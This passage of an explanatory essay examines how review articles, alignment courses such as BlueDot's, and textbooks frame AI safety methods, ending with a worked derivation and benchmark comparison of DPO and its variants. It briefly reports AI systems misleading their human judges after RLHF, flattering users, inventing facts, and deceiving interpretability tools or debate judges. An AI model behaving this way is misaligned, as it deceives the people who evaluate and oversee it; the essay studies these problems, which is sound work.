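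An average article received about 11% fewer citations in each year after a review article first covered it. McMahan and McFarland put the loss after a third review at about 30%, but their own formula gives about 21%. They measured exposure to reviews as the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of reviews, which is 1 after the first review and 2 after the third. With their coefficient of −0.119, the third review leaves e^(−0.238), or 79%, of the original citations.

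Among articles that reviews did cite, the median loss was much larger, at nearly 40%. The 11% is an estimate for a hypothetical article with average characteristics, from a model that estimates a separate review effect for every article. More than nine in ten articles never appeared in an Annual Review, so they provide no information about that effect, and McMahan and McFarland warn that these articles may pull the average towards zero. In their model that let the effect vary only by journal, the average loss was about 33%, much closer to the median. The median is therefore the better guide to what typically happened to a reviewed paper.

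The model still predicted at least a small gain in citations for around 30% of the reviewed articles, and about an eighth of those more than doubled their citations. McMahan and McFarland drew a network for each review to find out which papers gained. They drew each paper the review cited as a point, and joined two points whenever another author cited both papers. They then compared the seven years before the review with the seven years after. Before a review, the papers tended to form tight clusters with a few links between them. Afterwards the clusters loosened, and more of the links ran through a few central papers.

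The new hubs were often papers that had bridged two clusters. A 1996 review of insect populations, for example, covered several separate groups of studies on geography and evolution, along with recent genetic work. In the following years, papers that cited the geographical studies increasingly cited the genetic ones too. But the effects were modest. A paper among the top 5% for both centrality and bridging gained about a tenth of a standard deviation in centrality. When McMahan and McFarland compared about 6,500 reviews with similar articles published elsewhere, the effect on clustering fell to a third of its earlier size, which means much of the loosening would have happened without an invited review.

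That comparison is also the main reason for caution in applying the results to surveys on arXiv. Many of the similar articles were reviews that no Annual Reviews editor had commissioned. The matched results therefore measure the added effect of an invitation from a prestigious journal, and a typical DPO survey belongs in the comparison group. The database also left out conference proceedings, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work. For both reasons, we can't assume that a DPO survey reduces citations to the papers it cites by 11%, or by 40%.

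McMahan and McFarland found that later authors typically cite a review in place of the papers it covers. The same could happen with alignment surveys. If later authors also read only the review, they miss the papers' limitations sections, though we can't tell from citation counts what anyone read. A paper that connects two lines of work has not necessarily been tested better than other papers. If surveys make such papers central to a field, students will build their understanding of it around the work that was easiest to relate to the rest.

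### Reviews that cite one side

Citation counts show which papers get attention, but checking whether reviewers used the evidence fairly requires following a single claim through the literature. Greenberg developed a method for this in 2009 and found that reviews did the most to spread the findings of primary studies. Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, adapted the method to study whether people who have had a heart attack should change the fat they eat.

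Four randomised trials had tested the diet by 1968. One, in Oslo, found that patients on the diet had fewer further heart attacks, but it found no significant effect on deaths from all causes. The other three gave negative or unclear results. Leng found 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that discussed these trials. In 28 of them, the authors concluded that the trials supported the diet, and 23 of those cited only the Oslo trial. Only nine of the 62 reviews cited all four trials.

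Counting citations would not have revealed this. The Oslo trial had 57 and the other three had 64 between them, so the literature as a whole looked balanced. Leng's data also cannot show why so many reviewers left trials out. Some may have ignored results they disliked. Others may have found only the Oslo trial, perhaps through an earlier review, and drawn the conclusion it supported in good faith. None of the reviewers described a systematic search, so their readers could not tell which had happened.

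A claim can also spread with very little evidence. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) traced citations through 3,693 documents for two familiar claims, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. About 80% of the citation paths for the crop figure, and about 60% for the water figure, led to documents that gave neither data nor a source, or did not even contain the number. Only around 1.5% of the documents cited as support had original data.

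A number with bad references can still be roughly right. Puy and colleagues combined the available data and got a range of 45% to 90% for irrigation's share of water withdrawals, with most estimates between 70% and 85%. The data supported the crop figure less well, with a range of 18% to 50% for wheat and maize and most estimates below 40%.

In their study, authors carelessly added hedges to a claim almost as often as they dropped them. In 9% of citation paths, a hedged claim such as "up to 40%" became a flat one, and in about 8%, a flat claim gained a hedge that its source did not have. Most of these authors were writing original research and mentioned the number in the first lines of their introductions, so the study is better evidence about background citations than about surveys. Nobody has traced a claim about DPO in this way, so we don't know whether surveys of alignment methods drop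 more hedges than they add.

### Machine-written surveys and arXiv's response

Language models have made surveys much easier to produce. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare the growing number of surveys to an attack that shuts down a website by flooding it with requests. They collected 10,063 computer science papers posted to arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in their titles. The number posted each year grew throughout the period, and grew faster from about 2022. The papers' scores from a program that detects machine-written text also rose after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Lin and colleagues also saw more than five reviews appear in about a month on one fashionable topic, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

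They also compared the reference lists of ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic and found that any two shared 60% to 70% of their references on average. They consider this possible evidence, but not proof, that the surveys' authors relied on the same AI tools. Careful authors writing about the same topic would also cite many of the same papers, so the figure means little unless we know how much such surveys overlapped before language models. Whatever the cause, a reader who sees ten surveys agree should not treat them as ten independent opinions. If they all restate the same method papers, they add little to what the methods' inventors already claimed.

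Detectors can also give misleading results. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested two other detectors on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. One flagged no papers, while the other flagged 13.1% of the review papers and 1.9% of the rest, which suggests that it misclassified ordinary survey prose as machine writing. The detector that Lin and colleagues used may have a similar bias, though a constant bias would not explain a rise after 2022. Detectors also cannot distinguish a paper written entirely by a model from one in which a model only polished the English of someone writing in a second language.

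In October 2025, arXiv introduced a peer-review rule for computer science surveys and position papers. HKUST Library quotes arXiv as explaining that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results. The Decoder reports that arXiv described many of the surveys as little more than an "annotated bibliography". ArXiv also said the rule was not really new, because surveys had never been an official content type and moderators had accepted them at their own discretion.

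Elazar and Antoniak tested the reasoning behind the rule and found it partly right. In 2025, one detector, judging by titles and abstracts, flagged 43.3% of computer science reviews as machine-written, compared with 23.3% of other papers. But there were so many more of the other papers that the flagged ones outnumbered flagged reviews almost six to one. The rule also affects some fields far more than others. Reviews and position papers made up about half of the papers in Computers and Society, but only 2% to 3% of those in Computer Vision. Of all the topics they examined, "safety research", a broad label from a library catalogue, had the highest share, at nearly 60%. They could only study papers that arXiv had posted, so they could not tell how many poor surveys its moderators were already turning away.

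Unreviewed surveys can still reach readers despite the rule. Stanford Libraries responded to it by inviting Stanford authors to post theirs in the university's repository. Peer review also takes time, so a survey that waits for acceptance will be more carefully checked but may miss comparisons that come out in the meantime.

The rule did not stop the growth in submissions either. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 papers, about twice as many as two years earlier, and its staff and moderators faced almost 9,000 support requests. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a limit on all submitters from 1 October and called it a stopgap. Each person can now submit up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the total. In a blog post the next day, Avasthi (2026) acknowledged the pressure on volunteers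 but objected that their spare time would now decide how much science gets published each month. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reported in November that the limit had sharpened a wider argument about how to protect the literature from poor AI-written work.

These measures may reduce the number of bad surveys, but they do little about the problem in the eighteen entries above. Authors can restate inventors' claims in a peer-reviewed survey as easily as in an unreviewed one, and the 2025 rule does not cover the related-work sections of ordinary papers.

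### What newcomers would do without surveys

Despite these faults, newcomers to the field still need surveys. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that researchers posted about 153,000 computer science papers to arXiv in 2025, more than 400 a day. A student who read the original papers instead would still have to choose among them, and would probably choose the famous ones. That selection would be no fairer than a survey writer's, and much less informed.

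Simplification also helps make a field possible. McMahan and McFarland argue that a new area of research is full of contradictions and confusion, and that outsiders accept it only once someone has made it simple and coherent. Another review they examined linked climate modellers who studied the atmosphere with others who modelled economies and politics. Later authors cited the two kinds of work together more often. The groups lost some of their separate identity, but readers got a more complete picture of climate change.

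Much of what a DPO survey teaches a newcomer is sound as well. Xiao and colleagues derive DPO from the RLHF objective, as the online lesson on DPO variants does, catalogue the training datasets, and explain what each family of variants tries to change. A student who has read their survey knows what the methods are and where to find the papers, but still has little basis for choosing among them. Liu and colleagues ran experiments to address that gap. Many survey authors won't have the time or computing power to do the same, but they could add a few words to each entry to say that a method's inventors reported a gain and that nobody else had yet confirmed it.

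## How courses and textbooks choose and order methods

A course designer has to leave out most of the field, whereas a survey writer can mention eight successors to DPO in one paragraph. BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI safety, offered an AI alignment course in March 2024 with seven weekly sessions followed by a project. According to its *Template Session Plan* (2024), participants prepared for two to three hours before each session, which lasted an hour and fifty minutes. That left about thirty hours for the risks of AI, several families of techniques, governance and careers.

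BlueDot's course grew out of an earlier one called AGI Safety Fundamentals. The late 2022 syllabus for that earlier course, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, often assigned a blog post about a paper in place of the paper itself. For the week on learning from human feedback, participants read four such posts, all from the companies that had done the research, and then one full paper of their choice. Many participants were new to the subject, and a ten-minute post is much easier to follow than a technical paper, but most would have learned about three of the four pieces of research only through the developers' announcements.

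Exercises also have to work in the time available. In BlueDot's session on RLHF, participants chose from a list of ten known problems, such as flattering the user or inventing facts, and had seven minutes to get a real chatbot to show one. Staff had reproduced eight of the ten on ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2024. The exercise favoured criticism because a chatbot's failures are easy to show. A controlled comparison of two training methods takes far longer, so participants in a course like this will rarely see one.

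The topics then need an order that people can remember. BlueDot's facilitators introduced the problems with RLHF partly as "the motivations for next week's content", which was scalable oversight, or methods that help people judge AI work too complex for them to check unaided. The plan for the following week included a reminder that these improvements "still didn't give us confidence" that a model was truly aligned, then moved on to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A single lecture title can also pair a problem with a method meant to address it. The University of Chicago's *Course roadmap* has a lecture called "Superposition & SAEs". Superposition is when a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, and SAEs, or sparse autoencoders, are small networks trained to separate those concepts.

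BlueDot's sequence is a fairly mild progress narrative, because RLHF, scalable oversight and interpretability do different jobs and aren't alternatives to each other in the way DPO variants are. Students may still conclude that each week's methods solved more of the previous week's problem than anyone has shown.

### What participants liked and what they read

*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, by BlueDot's Adam Jones (2024), is an unusually frank account of what the team learned about its course's readings, exercises and discussions. Three of its findings suggest ways a course could drift towards a progress narrative.

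The team judged readings largely by participants' ratings. Core readings averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings, and 91% of them averaged more than 4.0. Videos averaged highest, at 4.5. Beginners can judge whether a reading is clear and enjoyable, but usually not whether its claims have held up. Most of the very low ratings came from people who found a reading too easy or too hard. A neat account of a problem and its solution is probably more pleasant to read than a paper full of conflicting results, so a team that kept replacing its lowest-rated readings could gradually fill a course with neat accounts.

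Nothing in the retrospective shows that this happened. The four lowest-rated readings were an article about the chip maker Nvidia, an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, advice on getting feedback, and a paper on trends in computing power, and none was a critique of an alignment technique. They scored between 3.7 and 3.9, so even the least popular readings did fairly well. Jones's team looked for substitutes that would "hit the same learning points", so ratings seem to have affected how the course explained a topic more than which topics it covered.

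The second finding was that an optional reading rarely reached more than 20 participants, unless an exercise mentioned it or it had once been core. Jones sensibly concluded that the team should spend most of its effort on core readings, but the finding also means that a caveat in the optional list reaches very few people. The count may be too low, because participants could read something without marking it as read. Jones also suggested that those 20 might be the most engaged people on the course. If so, the participants most likely to become researchers may also be the most likely to see the caveats.

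Jones's third observation was that, in discussions, asking people how they could improve a proposal "seemed more productive" than asking only why it might be insufficient, or whether it would be useful. This was an impression from running sessions, not a measurement. It is plausible, since trying to improve a proposal gives a group more to do. But a group that always starts there may never ask whether to drop the proposal. In the session on debate, a technique in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, participants spent four minutes inventing extensions and eight discussing in pairs how to test them and why they might fail. They more or less took the value of debate itself for granted. However, people do have to find a method's faults before they can improve it, and later in the same session participants taught each other about other oversight methods, including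 why each might not work.

### One course from 2022 to 2026

Successive versions of a syllabus give better evidence of what its designers changed. The table follows a few readings and topics from Ngo's syllabus to BlueDot's current course, *Technical AI Safety*. The 2024 column covers a revision of the alignment course that is undated but includes a paper from May 2024.

| Reading or topic | Late 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
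|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper proposing debate (2018) | Core | Core | Core | Replaced by optional readings |
| Post describing a flaw in debate (2020) | Core | Optional | Not listed | Not listed |
| Weak-to-strong generalization (2023) | Not yet published | Not yet published | Core | Optional |
| Papers on sparse autoencoders (2023–24) | Not yet published | Not yet published | Optional, with a core explainer | Optional |
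| Critiques of interpretability | None | None | One core | One core, four optional |
| Agent foundations | Part of a week | One unit | None | None |

Debate comes closest to the pattern in which a method stays on the syllabus while reading about its problems becomes optional or disappears. Its inventors hoped that a person could judge questions too hard to answer alone, because the true side would be easier to defend. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a difficulty: a dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that, in the worst case, the judge would have to check an impossibly large number of smaller claims. Ngo assigned their post as core reading in the same week as the original proposal. In 2023, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* kept the proposal as core reading but listed the post as optional, along with a report that two-turn debate had not helped people answer hard comprehension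 questions. By 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* still had the proposal as core reading but did not list the post at all.

In the introduction to the 2023 unit, BlueDot stated that debate depends on truthful arguments being more persuasive, and directed readers to the optional list for objections. By 2024, participants were also reading BlueDot's own overview of scalable oversight. In 2026, BlueDot removed the proposal itself from the core readings, and BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* now has four optional readings about debate, including one on empirical progress. But for a year or more, a participant who did only the required reading would have learned about the method without the best-known argument against it.

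BlueDot Impact has added critiques of interpretability to its course readings over time. In 2023, participants in *Unit 6* were supposed to identify the pros and cons of each approach, but none of the core or optional readings criticized the field. In the 2024 version of *Unit 6*, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" was one of five core readings. In the 2026 course, *Unit 4* has four core readings on how AI systems think, one of which calls mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest", and four of its five optional readings are also critical.

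A fast-track version of the course suggests how easily a critical reading can be dropped. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, also on interpretability, has the same core readings as the 2024 unit except for the critique, and takes 1 hour 40 minutes instead of two hours. If the designers were shortening the longer list, they saved twenty minutes by cutting the only critical reading. It is equally possible that they made the short list first and added the critique later.

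Courses have consistently included criticism of RLHF in their core readings. Ngo ended the week on RLHF with Christiano's argument that learning human values would probably require more than these techniques, and used it to introduce the methods in later weeks. In 2024, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* assigned a long paper on the open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF. In 2026, its *Unit 2* includes a shorter piece on RLHF's problems among three core readings. This lesson is called "Teaching AI right from wrong", but another BlueDot page lists the same readings under "RLHF and its limits". Students could easily take a different message from each title.

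Critical readings like these can support a progress narrative. A critique of RLHF, for example, gives a course designer a reason to move on to scalable oversight. A critique of interpretability is harder to use this way when interpretability is the last technique in the sequence. BlueDot's decision to make such a critique a core reading is therefore better evidence that it wants to present doubts than its longer record of criticising RLHF is.

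The original DPO paper was only an optional reading in 2024, and the RLHF unit included none of DPO's variants. The rankings of DPO variants discussed earlier are more of a problem for technical courses, such as Lambert's, than for broad introductions.

The course dropped agent foundations although no one had shown that it had failed. Agent foundations is mathematical research on how to describe an AI system that is part of the world it reasons about. Ngo gave it part of a week, and the course outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* (2023) gives it a unit of its own, but it was gone by March 2024. One reasonable defence of the cut is that a beginner gains little from one week on such a difficult subject. But a student who compared the 2023 and 2024 syllabuses might assume that researchers had tested the idea and rejected it.

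The current course seems to depend less on a fixed sequence. One outline, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, puts the unit on detecting dangerous behaviour before the one on understanding AI, and another, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, reverses them. The designers could not easily have swapped the two if each unit had been written as the solution to the one before.

### How quickly new work arrives

Techniques can enter these courses within months. The core readings in Ngo's late 2022 syllabus included at least four pieces of technical research from that year. In March 2024, BlueDot's participants browsed features from a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic, which develops Claude, had described the previous October. Weak-to-strong generalization, which tests whether a weak model's imperfect supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities, appeared in a December 2023 paper. It was in the core readings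 for BlueDot in 2024 and in *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a reading list for a university-style fellowship.

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, revises its introductory course between terms. The interpretability week in its spring outline, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), covered probes and graphs of a model's internal steps. By summer, MAIA had added natural language autoencoders, a new technique for putting a model's internal activity into words. The evidence on techniques this new is almost certainly unsettled when students first learn about them.

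Courses can adopt critical results just as quickly. A 2024 paper found that RLHF could teach language models to mislead the people who judged them. It was core reading in the Spring 2025 curriculum and is core in MAIA's *Week 2*, where students are expected to explain how RLHF "somewhat" improves alignment while leaving important gaps. The broader paper on RLHF's open problems, which BlueDot made core reading in 2024, is only recommended in MAIA's *Week 2*.

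MAIA's *Week 6* ends with an argument by Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, that interpretability tools will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be one defence among several. Students have to be able to give the strongest case for and against relying on these tools. A general critique of interpretability is in the second tier of readings, and the two best-known sparse autoencoder papers are in the third. In the Spring 2025 curriculum, one of those papers was a core reading, and the core readings included no critique. However, MAIA assigns no work between meetings, so few students probably read anything outside the core readings.

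Between 2022 and 2026, BlueDot's treatment of interpretability became much more critical, but its reading lists dropped the main objection to debate. These courses therefore didn't simply add methods and drop criticism. The evidence is limited to a handful of syllabuses, and reading lists don't record what facilitators said or what students remembered.

### How syllabus and textbook writers mark uncertainty

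A course designer can also express doubt in the text that connects the readings. Ngo described methods that break hard tasks into easier ones as "less well-verified on existing problems" than methods such as RLHF, but with stronger reasons to think they might work for much more capable systems. Ngo added that no technique yet had both advantages. This showed beginners that the later methods in the course were not simply better versions of the earlier ones. In the introduction to Alignment 201, a more advanced syllabus from October 2022, Ngo warned readers not to assume that the field agreed on whether a particular research direction was useful. BlueDot Impact similarly wrote in its overview that the field had no clear consensus about what counts as scalable oversight.

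Textbook writers have more room for such remarks. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a free online textbook written for the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). The project is described on the funding site Manifund as more than 600 pages covering technical strategies "and their limitations". Segerie also wrote the critique of interpretability that BlueDot made core reading in 2024, so at least one of the textbook's writers did not support new techniques uncritically.

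The overview of the book's chapter on scalable oversight mixes careful and less careful wording. CeSIA describes iterated distillation and amplification as "aimed at" producing better training signals, which states the method's purpose without claiming success. In amplification, a person solves harder tasks with the help of AI systems, and in distillation, a single model learns to imitate the result. The overview also presents distillation as addressing amplification's limitations, which is fair, because the two are steps of one method and distillation reduces the resources amplification needs. But it calls methods that supervise a model's reasoning "a more principled approach" than judging its outputs alone, which a student could easily read as a finding that such methods work better.

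*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, CRC Press, 2025), a textbook, takes a different approach. According to the contents page of the online edition, the first chapter covers malicious use, competition between AI developers, organisational failures, AI systems that escape control, and how these risks are connected. The book then introduces the basics of AI. Because one kind of risk doesn't replace another, this order doesn't suggest steady improvement. It also doesn't show how strong the evidence is for any technique, so readers have to get that from the text of later chapters.

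A third book uses a result's age to mark it as uncertain. *AI Safety & Security* (2026), which its author updates online, has a separate "Frontier" part for work from roughly the last twelve months. When a result "is superseded or matures", it moves into a chapter on its topic. The separate part is a useful warning, but a method can be a year old without anyone outside the original group having tested it, and the rule moves results into the topic chapters whether they have held up or been overtaken by newer work. The book's opening timeline divides the field into six eras, including an "Alignment Era" from 2019 to 2022 and an interpretability era from 2022 to 2024. The eras overlap, but their labels suggest that researchers finished with RLHF and moved on, although developers kept using it.

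### The case for courses

The people who built these courses argue that education helped create the field. Around 2020, the usual advice to newcomers was to read an online forum and talk to researchers. The forum had no reading order, and beginners could not tell important posts from half-finished ideas. Conversations took up researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask for them. A course gave newcomers a shared vocabulary and a rough overview of existing work, which they also needed to criticise that work or notice what was missing.

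BlueDot says in *Technical AI Safety* that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well. In March 2024, 74% of participants attended the last session before the projects, up from an estimated 44% a year earlier. Jones contrasted this with completion rates of 2% to 15% for typical eight-week online courses, but BlueDot has the advantage of selecting its participants and teaching them in small groups. The employment figure is harder to interpret because applicants are already interested in AI safety, and nobody knows how many would have entered the field without a course.

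BlueDot lists Nanda among its alumni. He went on to lead research in one of the areas the course covers, and then wrote the argument about deceptive AI that both BlueDot and MAIA now give their students. One case is weak evidence of a course's effect, but his shows that someone can start from a simplified introduction and later become a critic of the methods it taught.

If the builders are right about their influence, their choices of reading matter more. BlueDot describes itself as running "a talent pipeline, not just a course", and it introduces promising participants to employers and gives some of them grants. Other organisers also reuse its materials. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) passed Ngo's syllabus on to people who wanted to run their own groups, and *Technical AI Safety Reading List* is adapted, with full credit, from an AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus. Sharing saves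 each group weeks of work, but it can also mean that students who have never heard of a course's original designer inherit that person's decision about what is core.

Courses can introduce a field together with doubts about its methods. BlueDot now promises that participants will survey "the major open problems" in alignment, interpretability, evaluation and control. University courses for more technical students can go further. *AI Interpretability* is subtitled "Meaning, Methods, and Limits", and the schedule in Bau Lab's *Week 0* includes validation among the core techniques and later sets aside time for skepticism. In January 2026, a single class in Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* assigned both a paper on extracting features with sparse autoencoders and one reporting that these autoencoders can also "interpret" a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

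## Direct preference optimization and its variants

Technical courses can cover material that introductory ones leave out. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from the RLHF Book course, uses most of its slides to derive DPO line by line and two to cover its successors. That balance is sensible because no later experiment can overturn the derivation. Only experiments can show whether the successors work better, and their results so far conflict.

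### From a reward to a loss

RLHF starts from a reward r(x, y), a score for answer y to prompt x. Training looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, from which training starts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from π. A large β keeps π close to π_ref.

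This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, some algebra turns the objective into −β × KL(π ‖ π\*) plus a constant, where

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

A KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is π\* itself. π\* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers, with probabilities of 80% and 20% and rewards of 0 and 1. The best model gives the better answer 40% of the time if β is 1 and 99.98% of the time if β is 0.1.

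Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The next step needs an assumption about people. The Bradley–Terry model takes the chance that someone prefers one answer to another to be σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the two Z terms cancel. DPO then trains the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

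−log σ( β [log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x))] ).

The table uses two example answers of 20 tokens each (tokens are the word pieces a model reads and writes). It gives probabilities as natural logarithms because the probability of a whole answer is tiny.

| | Reference model | Partway through training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −30 | −31 | −1 |
| Rejected answer | −20 | −26 | −6 |

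The difference between the two changes in log-probability is 5. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.38, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that its implicit reward already ranks correctly.

In this example, the loss fell even though the preferred answer became less likely than it was before training, because DPO's loss depends only on how the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities changes. Lambert warns about this in the lecture and shows it in a real run. The model is also still about 148 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, because it strongly favoured the rejected answer before training.

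### Three repairs

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses overfitting. If the data always favour the same answer, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a few one-sided pairs can pull the model far from the reference. IPO's loss, (gap − 1/(2β))², instead gives the gap a target, which is 5 when β is 0.1. The pair in the example has already reached that target, so IPO would leave its gap unchanged and would narrow it if it grew.

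ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) removes the reference model and the separate round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that normally comes before DPO. It trains on the preferred answers with the usual SFT loss, plus a term that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is an answer's average probability per token.

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, corrects a mismatch between training and use. DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has changed since the reference model, but a model that is writing text has no reference model to consult. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO scores answers by that average directly and requires the preferred one to win by a margin, γ:

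−log σ( (β/|y_c|) log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) log π(y_r|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the length of the answer in tokens. The averages in the example are −1.55 and −1.30, so by SimPO's measure the model still has the pair in the wrong order.

| Method | Fault it was meant to fix | Loss on the example pair | Effect of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (β = 0.1) | Complexity of RLHF | 0.47 | Widens the gap, less forcefully than at the start |
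| IPO (β = 0.1) | Overfitting to one-sided preferences | 0 | None |
| ORPO (equal weights) | Extra training stage and reference model | 2.42, of which 0.87 is the odds term | Makes the preferred answer more likely and widens the gap |
| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | Training score that differs from the one used in writing | 1.70 | Pushes hard to reverse the order |

The losses are on different scales, so only the last column can be compared across methods. The four methods disagree about this pair, and the faults are all real. But until the gap reaches IPO's target, DPO and IPO move the model in the same direction on a pair and differ only in how strongly. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) argued in its first version that as β approaches zero, the updates from IPO, SimPO and three other variants align with DPO's. People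 train with larger values of β, but the result makes it less surprising when variants perform similarly.

### A list of repairs and a verdict on them

Lambert introduces the variants with the sentence "Each variant tweaks the loss to fix a limitation", and the slides give formulas for IPO, ORPO and SimPO but no scores. Below the formula for SimPO, Lambert adds that the algorithm matters "far less than the base model and the data", and that many papers went on making small changes anyway. Such a correction rarely appears so soon in teaching materials, and without it a student could easily see the list as a record of progress.

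The slide gives no numbers for this verdict, but the SimPO paper has some. Meng and colleagues ran DPO from four starting models, two of them with preference data made from the model's own answers. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with another model's, DPO scored between 15.1% and 40.3%. SimPO scored 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO. The starting model and data together therefore made about four times as much difference as the largest gain from the new loss. The effect of data alone is harder to determine. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a curated mixture of preference data outperformed larger datasets, but the study used only DPO, so it cannot show that data matter more than the algorithm.

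A practitioner who has chosen a model and a dataset still has to pick a loss, and switching losses often means changing one line of code. A gain of three points would be worth having even if a better base model would bring twenty. That the loss has a smaller effect is a good reason not to spend a year inventing another variant, but it only weakly justifies ignoring the choice among existing ones.

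Other papers repeat the gains without the verdict. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, describes SimPO as "outperforming DPO and other variant methods significantly", without naming the models or tests. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) avoids this in a short list, saying that later work "modifies that objective in various ways" and then describing each change without calling any of them an improvement. In a worked example about an adviser for medical decisions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends DPO for learning from feedback that has already accumulated and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, when the model needs to explore.

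SimPO added a hand-tuned margin, and Xiao et al., in *SimPER*, removed both the margin and β. They report gains of up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and write that SimPER "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches", the same words Meng et al. had used for SimPO.

### SimPO and ORPO in other hands

Meng and colleagues tuned more carefully than most. They searched learning rates separately for each method and warned that earlier papers had probably underestimated how much this mattered. On AlpacaEval 2, with scores adjusted for answer length, IPO, KTO, ORPO and another variant, CPO, all scored below plain DPO from all four starting models. Only SimPO and R-DPO, which penalises length, beat DPO from any of them. Someone reading these results in 2024 would have concluded that most of the published repairs to DPO had made it worse.

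The results differ in another table of the same paper. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, one Mistral model scored 42.2% after ORPO, 22.2% after SimPO and 21.8% after DPO. A Mistral model that already followed instructions scored higher after DPO (40.3%) than after ORPO (36.9%). Meng and colleagues suggested that ORPO had held up on the first model because its loss includes a term for ordinary training on the preferred answers.

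SimPO's lead shrank in a broader test of eight methods by Gorbatovski and colleagues. They mostly used Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and tried at least six values of β for every method, usually with four learning rates each.

| Comparison | Model | Test | SimPO minus DPO, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | +3.8 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B | Arena-Hard | +7.5 |
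| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | +0.8 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Arena-Hard | +2.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2 | −0.9 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3B | Arena-Hard | −0.4 |

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult technical questions, also marked by a GPT-4 model. The two teams used very similar data for the 8-billion-parameter models, and tuning may explain much of the difference. Meng and colleagues tried values of β for DPO down to 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues went lower and got their best result on the larger model at 0.003. If a lower β would also have helped the slightly older Llama model, Meng and colleagues, though careful, left their baseline a few points too low. The versions of Llama and the earlier training also differed, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

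The study also shows how much a method can gain from changes that have little to do with its central idea. ORPO was designed to train a base model directly, without a separate fine-tuning stage. Used that way, it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the model first and then applied only ORPO's odds term, the score rose by more than nine points to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. In a separate set of runs, adding a strength parameter like DPO's β brought another 3.5 points.

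They made the same two changes to ASFT, a similar one-stage method, and the abstract of the 2025 version says the changes brought both methods level with DPO. But in the paper's main table, ASFT scored 20.8% on the 8-billion-parameter model and DPO scored 26.8%. The version published in 2026 claims only that the changes improved both methods. A lecturer who relied on the 2025 abstract would have taught that the methods matched DPO, which the data did not show.

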